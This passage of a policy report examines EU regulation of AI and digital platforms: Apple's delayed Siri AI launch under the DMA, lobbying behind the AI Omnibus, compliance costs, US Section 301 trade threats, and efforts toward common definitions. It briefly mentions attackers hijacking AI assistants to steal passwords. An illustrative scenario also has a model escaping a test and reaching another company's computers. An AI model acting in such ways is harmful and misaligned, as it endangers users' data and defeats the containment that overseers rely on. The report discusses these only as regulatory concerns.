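Siri AI can read a user's messages, search her files and act inside other companies' apps. Under the DMA, Apple must let competing assistants use the same iPhone functions. Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the law would give any AI system nearly unlimited access to the phone, and that attackers can hijack such systems to steal passwords or change files. It designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the functions safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

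The Commission refused. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the plan a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no competing assistant would have an equal chance of being chosen. He also said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". That is true, but Apple would break the DMA by launching Siri AI without opening the same functions to competitors. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) made the same point about earlier features.

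Apple's account is incomplete too. The DMA lets a company protect the integrity of its system if the measures are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Apple and the Commission therefore disagree about which protections are necessary, how soon competitors get access and who decides. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) reports that a Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had never supplied a concrete proposal for the agent or details of how it would work. The official also said that Apple's plan could have entrenched Siri AI for at least two years before others could compete. Neither side has published the proposals, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

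Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke to Virkkunen on 30 June, and both sides kept talking. Apple released the new iPhone software on 14 September without Siri AI in the EU. Aymeric (2026) reports in *Siri AI* that Bloomberg expects Europeans to wait until 2027 at the earliest.

### Legal uncertainty or bargaining

A company that delays a product may be unsure what the law requires, or may want to pressure the regulator. Hart (2026) writes in *Apple wants Europe to blink* that Apple wants iPhone users to blame the EU. According to MacRumors, hundreds of them wrote to the Commission to complain. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Hart that the delay was "very much a lobbying tactic". Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, was more cautious. He said that opening up a system carries real security risks, but that British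 and American judges had doubted some of Apple's arguments about them.

To help tell the two explanations apart, officials can check where else the company has withheld the product. OpenAI kept Advanced Voice Mode and Sora out of Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU, which makes pressure on Brussels an unlikely motive. Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, reports that Chinese users must wait for Siri AI too. The delay there has a different cause, since China requires approval for such services, but it shows that Apple also holds products back outside the EU. Fritz and Giardini, who track AI rules around the world, give further examples from China, including OpenAI's departure in 2024.

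A company's claim that a rule creates a risk is also weaker if the company accepts the same risk where the rule does not apply. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, where outside software already has fairly free access. This weakens Apple's security argument but doesn't defeat it, because people carry their phones everywhere and a phone often holds more private data than a Mac.

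The way a delay ends can also help show what caused it. Apple brought Live Translation to the EU after three months and attributed the wait to extra engineering for the DMA, which is consistent with a real compliance problem. Apple Intelligence arrived after five months with no change to the DMA, so either Apple had resolved its doubts or it had gained nothing by withholding the product. It also arrived with French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, which Apple needed to finish anyway, so part of a delay that a company blames on regulation may be time it needed for translation.

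Both explanations are probably right for Siri AI. The security problem is real, but Apple also stood to gain an 18-month lead over its competitors, and it chose to announce the dispute to its customers. An official in this position should ask early for a written technical proposal with dates. If the company does not provide one, the regulator can write the specification itself, as the Commission did in July 2026 for AI services on Android.

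### The campaign before the AI Omnibus

Companies that want to change a rule do best when others want the same change. US technology companies opposed much of the AI Act from the start, and in the summer of 2025 European companies and governments joined the call for delay.

In June 2025 the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing and also wanted a pause. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, sent the Commission a letter asking it to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause.

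The Commission changed its position within five months. In September Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended pausing the high-risk rules until the EU understood their drawbacks better. France and Germany called for a 12-month delay at a summit in Berlin on 18 November. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus the next day.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems (company heads) | 16 months for systems classified by use, 12 months for those in regulated products |
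| 12-month delay for high-risk systems (France and Germany) | At least that for all of them |
| Two-year pause for general-purpose models (company heads) | Refused; the duties began in August 2025 |
| AI in industrial products to follow product law (European manufacturers) | Granted for machinery; possible partial relief for other products |
| More time to mark the output of older systems (AI companies) | Four months; the Commission had proposed six |

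More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions protested in November 2025 that the Commission's digital proposals would roll back fundamental rights. They could not prevent the delay, but its opponents did win the ban on nudification tools, which Parliament and the governments added without any company asking for it.

The largest changes helped manufacturers, hospital suppliers and vendors of software for employers, many of them European, while the duties that most affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed in place. This is partly because the model duties took effect a month after the companies' letter, too soon for any amendment. *Nobody is governing AI* (Snow, 2026) attributes the retreat to lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from Washington, but omits the role of Europeans.

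The campaign also had a good argument for postponement, because the technical standards were late and a company cannot design a product to a standard that does not exist. Snow reports that European officials defended the postponement as a way to spare smaller European firms. The missing standards alone would have justified some postponement, so it does not prove that lobbying worked. But they are a weaker justification for giving the same extra time to companies that could already comply.

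### What companies spend on lobbying

The best-known figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. In October 2025 they added up the lobbying spending that 733 digital companies and associations had declared in the EU's transparency register. The total was €151 million a year, a third more than the €113 million they had counted in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft, Apple and Amazon at about €7 million each. The 733 organisations employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

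These sums cover lobbying on all digital laws, not just the AI Act, so they can't be used to work out what the companies spent on the Omnibus. Companies report their own spending, often in broad bands, and some of the 733 organisations are European. The register also leaves out most lobbying in national capitals, where governments decided whether to support the delay, so the true total is probably higher.

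Spending is a poor measure of influence. Meta's €10 million is about half an hour of its worldwide revenue, so money hardly limits how much it can lobby. Officials can learn more from the register's lists of meetings and from comparing a company's written proposals with the text that legislators adopt. A matching phrase does not prove that the company caused the change, but it can help officials decide whose arguments to check.

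### What the rules cost

Fritz and Giardini use incident reports to illustrate duplicated work, the companies' strongest complaint. Suppose an attack on a hospital's AI system exposes patients' records and harms a patient. Under EU cybersecurity law, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours. The GDPR gives it 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, the system's provider will usually have up to 15 days to report a serious incident under the AI Act. Each authority needs different facts, but the same engineers have to supply them while trying to repair the system.

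The problem grows when a company sells in many countries. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 national and regional AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found that governments with the same principles imposed different duties. Over 40% of the EU's requirements concerned accountability, while the largest share of China's, over 30%, concerned fairness. They argue that small companies suffer most, because compliance takes a larger share of a start-up's income. That burden is a better argument for common forms and a single place to report incidents, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, than for dropping the duties.

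In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's cost because they supply most of Europe's advanced AI. US chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers likely to have passed the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. Nagrath also objects to basing fines on a company's total turnover, because a fine could far exceed what the product in question earns. Microsoft's AI business, for example, was expected to bring in about $13 billion a year when the company's total revenue was $281.7 billion. Chinese companies, she argues, avoid most of this burden and can spend more on catching up.

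The market figures show that US companies carry most of the total compliance cost, but not that their share is disproportionate. A company with most of the customers will do most of the compliance work, but it also gets most of the revenue. The turnover rule applies to Chinese companies too. Alibaba, which earns little in Europe and a great deal in China, could face an even larger fine relative to its European sales. Nagrath is right that the maximum fine can be far out of proportion to one product, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate. She doesn't estimate the total cost of compliance.

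The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, did publish one in 2021. It calculated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The estimate relied on a study for the Commission, and some of that study's researchers, at the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected to how the Center had used their work. Their study had found that compliance could add up to about 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the figure is 10% and those systems cost as much as others, the average increase across all AI is much smaller:

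0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7%

Even this is an upper estimate, because the 17% figure assumed a company that wasn't already doing any of the required testing or record-keeping. The CEPS researchers have the stronger argument, but an average doesn't show the cost to a small firm whose only product is high-risk. Such a firm would also have to set up a quality management system, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing.

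Both sides also based their estimates on the Commission's original proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so their figures are almost no help in estimating what OpenAI or Google now spends to comply. The companies have that information. An official who is told that a duty is too expensive can ask the company how many staff work on it, how much it spends on outside fees, and what work it would have done without the law.

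## Enforcing under trade pressure from the United States

A company that objects to a European rule can also complain to the US government, which cannot cancel a European fine but can put tariffs on European goods. Exporters who lose sales may then ask their own governments to restrain the Commission. In 2024 the EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States. An extra tariff of five percentage points would cost about €26 billion a year if trade stayed the same, roughly 30 times Google's DMA fine of July 2026. American importers would bear part of that, but much of the rest would fall on European businesses outside the technology sector, such as carmakers and winegrowers.

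The Commission is exposed to this pressure because it both negotiates the EU's trade deals and enforces its digital laws. The commissioners, including the one for trade, adopt major decisions together. By contrast, the GDPR requires national data protection authorities to act independently of their governments.

### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), "commerce" includes services and investment, so the law can cover app stores as well as steel. A case has six steps:

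1. USTR opens a case on its own initiative or after a petition, which it must accept or reject within 45 days.
2. It asks the foreign government for consultations.
3. A committee of officials reviews the evidence and holds hearings.
4. USTR decides whether the practice is unfair and harms US commerce, generally within 12 months.
5. It proposes measures and invites public comments.
6. It imposes tariffs or other restrictions, suspends trade concessions, or signs an agreement in which the other government ends the practice or pays compensation.

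The measures lapse after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue them.

USTR must act if it finds that a practice breaks a trade agreement or is otherwise "unjustifiable", but it may choose whether to act if it finds the practice only "unreasonable or discriminatory". An unreasonable practice need not break any international rule, so USTR could impose tariffs over the DMA without showing that the law violates a treaty.

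| Case | Opened | Finding | Tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes in seven countries, five of them European | 2019 and 2020 | December 2019 to January 2021 | 25% on some goods, suspended at once |
| Brazil: digital trade, ethanol, deforestation and other matters | 15 July 2025 | June 2026 | 25% from 22 July 2026, with exemptions |
| Forced labour: weak import bans in 60 economies | 12 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 10% to 12.5% from 24 July 2026; 10% for the EU |

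The Brazilian case is the closest precedent for a European one. USTR opened it alleging, among other things, that Brazil had punished American social media companies for refusing to censor political speech. That case took a year, but USTR can move faster. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that USTR reached its finding in the forced labour case in 82 days, and that the tariffs took effect hours after it announced them.

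The digital tax cases had a milder outcome. The announced tariffs would have raised about $850 million a year on about $3.4 billion of imports. USTR chose that amount to match what the taxes would cost American companies. Retaliation matched to the Google fine in the same way would also be fairly small. But Section 301 requires retaliation to be equivalent to the harm only when USTR has to act, and President Trump has promised something "substantial".

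### From the first threats to the order for an investigation

On 21 February 2025, a month into his second term, Trump signed a memorandum promising tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. The Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA two months later. On 27 July, Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped US tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

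The two sides have disagreed ever since about what the deal means for digital rules. In Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, says the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors". The Commission maintains that its laws were never up for negotiation. The joint statement of August 2025 does not name the DMA or the DSA. It commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the word "unjustified" allows both readings.

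On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under older competition law for favouring its own advertising technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump threatened a Section 301 case the same day. After the Commission fined X that December, USTR threatened European service companies directly. Transport Topics reported that USTR named companies including SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, and pointed out that US law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services.

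The next measure came on 23 December 2025, when the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The best known was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a commissioner. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two heads of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. None of them was a serving official, but HateAid has a formal role under the DSA as a "trusted flagger", whose reports platforms must handle first. Ahmed lives in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. A visa ban has little effect on an official who never travels to America, but it could do more to discourage the outside researchers and campaigners on whom regulators rely for evidence.

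In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and Section 301 became his main replacement for them. By April, the US Trade Representative's office and the Commission were also discussing the DMA. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Trade Representative Greer as saying that month that these discussions were happening "really for the first time ever". In late June, one day after the EU ratified the Turnberry deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

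The dispute peaked over four days in July. On the 21st, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a letter asking the president for a Section 301 case against the DMA and the DSA. According to ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), 25 members of the House of Representatives signed it. On the 23rd the Commission fined Google. Greer replied in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". On the 24th, according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026), Trump announced an immediate investigation and wrote that the penalties "will be entirely reversed".

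USTR must publish a notice to open a Section 301 case, so a presidential post does not open one. ITIF treated the case as under way, but Covington's August summary listed it only as something USTR might start, and there was no public sign of a formal opening by early December. Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others, according to *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post.

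This dispute is separate from the tariff that USTR proposed in November 2026. USTR (2026) based that proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. The rate for EU goods would be 15%, and comments are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Covington describes the overcapacity and forced labour cases as ways to rebuild the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. The stated grounds for both cases would remain even if the EU repealed the DMA.

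### Whether the rules single out American companies

The American complaint is strongest against the DMA. *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, counts six American companies among the seven "gatekeepers" the law covers, and 23 American services among the 24.

| | American | Chinese | European |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA gatekeepers | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, Meta, Microsoft | ByteDance | None |
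| DMA fines | Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million, Google €890 million | None | None |
| Very large platforms under the DSA, examples | Facebook, YouTube, X, LinkedIn | TikTok, AliExpress, Temu | Zalando, XVideos |
| DSA investigations, examples | X, Facebook, Instagram | TikTok, AliExpress, Temu | XVideos, XNXX |
| Largest GDPR fine | Meta €1.2 billion | TikTok €530 million | Much smaller |

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded, in a report by LexisNexis, that the rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU". The DMA presumes that a company of any nationality is a gatekeeper if it has €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and also runs a listed type of service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Companies can rebut the presumption, as Apple did for iMessage and Microsoft did for Bing.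 ByteDance tried and lost in court.

Legislators still chose those numbers and that list of services knowing which companies they would cover. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, told the Financial Times that the law should concentrate on the biggest American companies and should not include a European one just to please President Biden. His remark is better evidence of intent than anything in the final text. But a discrimination claim also requires a comparable European company that the law does not cover, and there are few candidates. Spotify is large enough, but the DMA does not cover music streaming, so Apple Music is excluded too.

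The pattern of fines adds little to the American case once the list of gatekeepers is given. The Commission has fined three of the seven. Choosing three at random would produce three American companies more often than not:

(6 × 5 × 4) / (7 × 6 × 5) = 120 / 210 ≈ 57%

The complaint is weak under the DSA, because the threshold of 45 million users also covers Chinese marketplaces, Czech pornography sites and the German clothes shop Zalando, which sued over its designation and lost. Stanciuc's article links to a report of a €550 million DSA fine for AliExpress, which would be more than four times the fine on X. European companies can also receive fines as large as Google's under general competition law. In 2016 the Commission fined a group of mostly European truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices.

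Trump accused the EU of using American companies as a "piggybank", and Greer calculated that its fines on Google came to more than 2% of the EU budget. Fines go into that budget once appeals are over, but member states' contributions fall by the same amount, so the Commission has no extra money to spend. Not all American companies agree with their government. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, called USTR's threat a betrayal of "little tech", because the DMA helps small American companies compete with the largest ones.

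### Whether the rules restrict speech

US officials also object that the DSA exports European limits on speech. The law requires very large platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse". That phrase is vague, so a company facing a fine of up to 6% of turnover may delete lawful posts to be safe. Many platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, so their efforts to comply with the DSA can also restrict what Americans say to each other online.

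The best evidence for this worry is a letter that Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X. Breton warned Musk about spreading harmful content and mentioned the DSA. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not cleared the letter with von der Leyen. A candidate for the US presidency could reasonably take the letter as a threat.

The enforcement record gives less support to the American objection. The DSA leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal content, and it gives users a right to challenge deletions. The Commission fined X over its checkmark, its advertising register and its treatment of researchers, and none of these findings required the company to delete a post. Other parts of the X case, on illegal content and manipulation, remain open and could bear more directly on the objection.

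American companies face pressure from both European regulators and their own government. In August 2025 the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned them that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government might break US consumer law. A platform can avoid most of the conflict by applying European rules only in Europe. Officials who want a remedy to withstand American objections should therefore limit it to users in the EU.

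### Whether pressure changed enforcement

The clearest sign of political influence is a short delay. The Commission had planned to announce the Google advertising fine on 1 September 2025 but announced it four days later. During the delay, Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued for postponing the fine, according to Gay Pages SA's *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026), a copy of a Euronews article. The Commission may have delayed the X case for longer. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had put off a decision while it tried to settle the trade talks. It fined X in December, 17 months after the preliminary findings.

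Anthony Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that geopolitical pressure was not making Brussels abandon investigations of American companies (Sputnik's *欧盟委员会：欧盟不顾“地缘政治压力”将继续监管美国公司在欧运营* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the interview). He would probably have said this even if Brussels were dropping cases. Šefčovič's intervention is more informative because it is awkward for the Commission.

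The size of the fines is harder to interpret. Measured against Alphabet's revenue in the previous year, Google's fines have shrunk.

| Commission decision against Google | Fine | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping search, June 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% |
| Android, July 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% |
| Search advertising, March 2019 (later annulled) | €1.49 billion | 1.3% |
| Advertising technology, September 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% |
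| Search and Google Play, July 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% |

Trump was president for all five decisions. The largest fine came seven weeks after he put tariffs on European steel, so a trade dispute alone does not seem to have restrained the Commission in 2018. The falling share may reflect more caution since then. It also fell because Alphabet's revenue more than quadrupled over the period, while the calculation of a competition fine starts from sales in the affected market. The 2026 fine, the smallest, covered about two years of conduct under a new law, whereas the Android case covered seven.

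Comparing American and Chinese companies at the same stage is a better test of delay. Under the DSA, the Commission took 7 months from opening a case to its first preliminary findings for X and 18 for Meta. For the Chinese companies, it took 9 months for Temu and about 15 each for TikTok and AliExpress. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they don't show the Commission moving more slowly against American companies at that stage. There is more reason to suspect delay between the findings and the decision, when the commissioners become involved.

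An outsider would need four facts to tell restraint from ordinary delay:

- when the case team finished its draft decision, and when the Commission adopted it
- whether trade officials asked for changes in between
- whether the proposed fine fell after they did
- whether similar cases against non-American companies kept moving in the same weeks

Most of this is in internal files. The European Ombudsman can inspect them after a complaint, and journalists can request documents, though the Commission may refuse while a case is open. An official can make the record easier to defend by setting a target date early, calculating the fine before anyone outside the case team comments, and writing down the reason for each postponement.

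On the public evidence, American pressure delayed the Google fine by days and probably the X decision by months, but it has not visibly ended a case. Since Trump's July announcement, the AI Office has sent its first formal requests and the Commission has issued new findings against Meta. The Commission is also in talks with Apple about whether rival browsers can compete on iPhones, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority* (2026). Talks are less confrontational than a formal investigation, and outsiders cannot know how many investigations the Commission has decided not to open.

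### How Europe can respond

The EU's quickest response is to impose tariffs it has already prepared. In July 2025 it approved duties on about €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them because of the Turnberry deal. EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the suspension in August 2026, two weeks after Trump announced the investigation. The EU could also complain to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2020 that American Section 301 tariffs on China broke the organization's rules. The United States appealed to a body that no longer had enough judges to hear cases, so the ruling never took effect.

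The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, was written for this kind of dispute. It defines coercion as a country using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular decision. A threat to impose tariffs unless the EU reverses a fine fits that definition closely.

The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have about two months to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred, which requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must then try to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which may include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and investment, and the suspension of intellectual property rights. The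 process could take most of a year, while USTR needed less than five months to impose its forced labour tariffs.

The EU does not appear to have used the instrument yet. It came close in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland and President Macron of France called for its use. Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had to decide. Supporters credit the prospect of a united response, but falling financial markets and unease in Washington may have mattered as much. Opponents fear that using the instrument would provoke the larger trade war it is meant to deter, and countries that export heavily to America have the most to lose.

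European leaders became more willing to risk a confrontation in the autumn. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes leaders in late November as open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, which France has backed since 2018. The European Parliament has also attached conditions to the Turnberry deal. According to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the EU's commitments expire in December 2029, and the EU can suspend them if the United States has not carried out its own by the end of 2026.

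### Dependence on American cloud and AI services

Restricting services is the instrument's most powerful option and the hardest to use. The EU bought about €148 billion more in services from the United States than it sold there in 2024, so restrictions on services would hurt American companies more than tariffs on goods would. But Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. Limiting these companies' cloud services would disrupt European hospitals, banks and ministries first, and the Commission itself uses Microsoft 365.

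Washington could also cut off the services. Its export order of June 2026 was not aimed at Europe, but it led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within a day. Individuals can lose access too. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told Le Monde that American companies closed his accounts after the United States imposed sanctions on him in August 2025. The five Europeans barred that December faced only a travel ban, but the United States could impose sanctions on a regulator.

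American companies would also lose a great deal from a cut-off, because customers who fear one will look for other suppliers. The American AI industry cannot quickly replace the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The anti-coercion instrument allows Europe to limit exports of these machines, but doing so would reduce ASML's sales and invite retaliation, so the limits are more useful as a threat. A more modest, practical precaution is for ordinary officials to keep case files and evidence on systems that no foreign government can order a supplier to switch off.

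## Writing common definitions, standards and codes with companies

Fines take years and can provoke retaliatory tariffs, so officials have good reason to agree with companies in advance on what the rules mean. These agreements range from shared definitions, which commit nobody to anything, to codes of practice that companies sign. The most important is the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed and Meta refused to sign.

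### What each side lacks

Regulators lack technical knowledge. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July, and the engineers who trained the models work for the companies the team supervises.

Companies lack legal certainty because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how many tests are enough. A provider has to decide this before release, and a court may rule years later that it tested too little.

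Companies and regulators can waste months when they define the same word differently. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000, an international standard that many companies follow, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. An engineer using the ISO definition may assess the risk of a lawsuit or a late launch but leave out harm to other people that doesn't affect the company. The regulator then has to send the assessment back.

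*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends aligning definitions, standards and risk categories so that companies do not face contradictory requirements. It adds that alignment does not mean identical rules everywhere.

The argument assumes that companies and regulators both want clarity, which is not always true. A vague duty lets a company choose the cheaper interpretation and, if caught, claim that the law was unclear. Regulators can also benefit from broad wording, because it covers harms that nobody foresaw. Even a company that fully understands a rule may find it cheaper to break it. A shared understanding can prevent real misunderstandings and makes it harder for a company to feign one, but it cannot prevent disputes that come from opposed interests.

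### Words, facts, tests and aims

People who call for a "shared understanding" of AI can mean four different things. Suppose a model escapes from a test and reaches another company's computers.

| What the two sides share | In this case |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both use "serious incident" for the same events |
| Facts | Both know what the model did, and when |
| Tests | Both accept the same experiment as proof that the repaired barrier holds |
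| Aims | Both agree on how long to delay a release because of the remaining danger |

A regulator and a company can agree on definitions, facts and tests while disagreeing about aims. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to settle how to estimate the size of a blast. The two governments remained military opponents, but they could then check each other's compliance with a treaty limit. This required only that both preferred a reliable measurement to none. A company that expects to fail a test may not share that preference, so regulators still need the power to compel cooperation.

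Shared aims are easier to announce than common definitions or standards, but less useful to a regulator on their own. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the developers that accepted ten principles drawn up after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes their commitment to "a human-centred approach". Few people would object to that phrase, but an official cannot test a model against it.

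The instruments for reaching agreement ask different amounts of a company.

| Instrument | What the company commits to | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition | Nothing | Fewer disputes about which products a law covers |
| Matching table | Nothing | Less duplicated paperwork |
| Harmonised standard | Following a detailed text, if it chooses to | A legal presumption that it complies |
| Regulatory sandbox | Developing one product under supervision | Guidance, and protection from some fines |
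| Compliance dialogue | Explaining its practices to the AI Office | Early notice of objections |
| Code of practice | Following the text for every model it covers | Supervision based on the code |

### The OECD's definition of AI

The most successful common definition is the one for an AI system. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries that includes the United States, revised its definition in November 2023. The revised definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Act uses almost the same words. This wording replaced the Commission's 2021 proposal, which listed programming techniques and would soon have been outdated by new ones. The Council of Europe's AI convention and California's law on advanced models use similar wording.

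A company can therefore ask largely the same question in several places to find out whether its product counts as AI. The answer usually depends on whether the product "infers". According to the AI Act's recitals, software that only follows rules written by people does not infer, so a payroll program with fixed formulas falls outside the Act.

The OECD's definition specifies only what counts as AI, not what companies may do with it. The US government supports the definition but opposes many of the duties that the EU attaches to it.

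In draft guidance on reporting AI incidents, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align the AI Act with the OECD's common reporting framework "wherever possible". The draft covers high-risk systems but not the separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models.

### How far common words go

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined whether governments that use the same words mean the same things. They collected official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025, including the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Their software moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. It then scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

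NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they never appear apart. The researchers also measured how many other terms each term was linked to and how well connected those terms were.

| | EU | United States | China |
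|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | Safety/security |
| Terms best connected to other central terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Windows containing "safety" and its closest term | 715 | 14 | 128 |

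Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. They say the EU regulates a product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that has to work reliably, and China a service that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments cannot reconcile the three approaches.

The American result is much weaker than the table suggests, because it probably comes from a single phrase in a small collection of texts. That is too little evidence to establish what a government means by safety. The window moves one word at a time, so a term that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so the American texts probably contain it once, right next to "safety". "Reliability" probably also occurs once, a few words further away. By the same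 calculation, "health" occurs at least 65 times in the European texts. The published scores also imply that the American texts supplied only about 2,000 windows, compared with about 7,400 for the EU.

The Chinese result comes partly from the language, since *anquan* means both safety and security. The European result is better supported. But the study covers what governments write, and Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials may apply the texts differently.

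Guo and Zhang's broader point still holds despite these problems, because using the same term does not guarantee the same practice. But "incommensurable" is too strong, since companies already write single documents to address the laws of several jurisdictions, and Guo and Zhang themselves recommend better ways of translating between systems.

### Matching tables

One such translation is a crosswalk, a table that lists each requirement of one text beside the passage of another that covers the same subject. NIST, the US standards agency, has published crosswalks that link its voluntary AI risk framework to the OECD's principles and to Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote a template safety framework that developers can adapt, and marked which measure in the EU's code of practice each passage is meant to satisfy.

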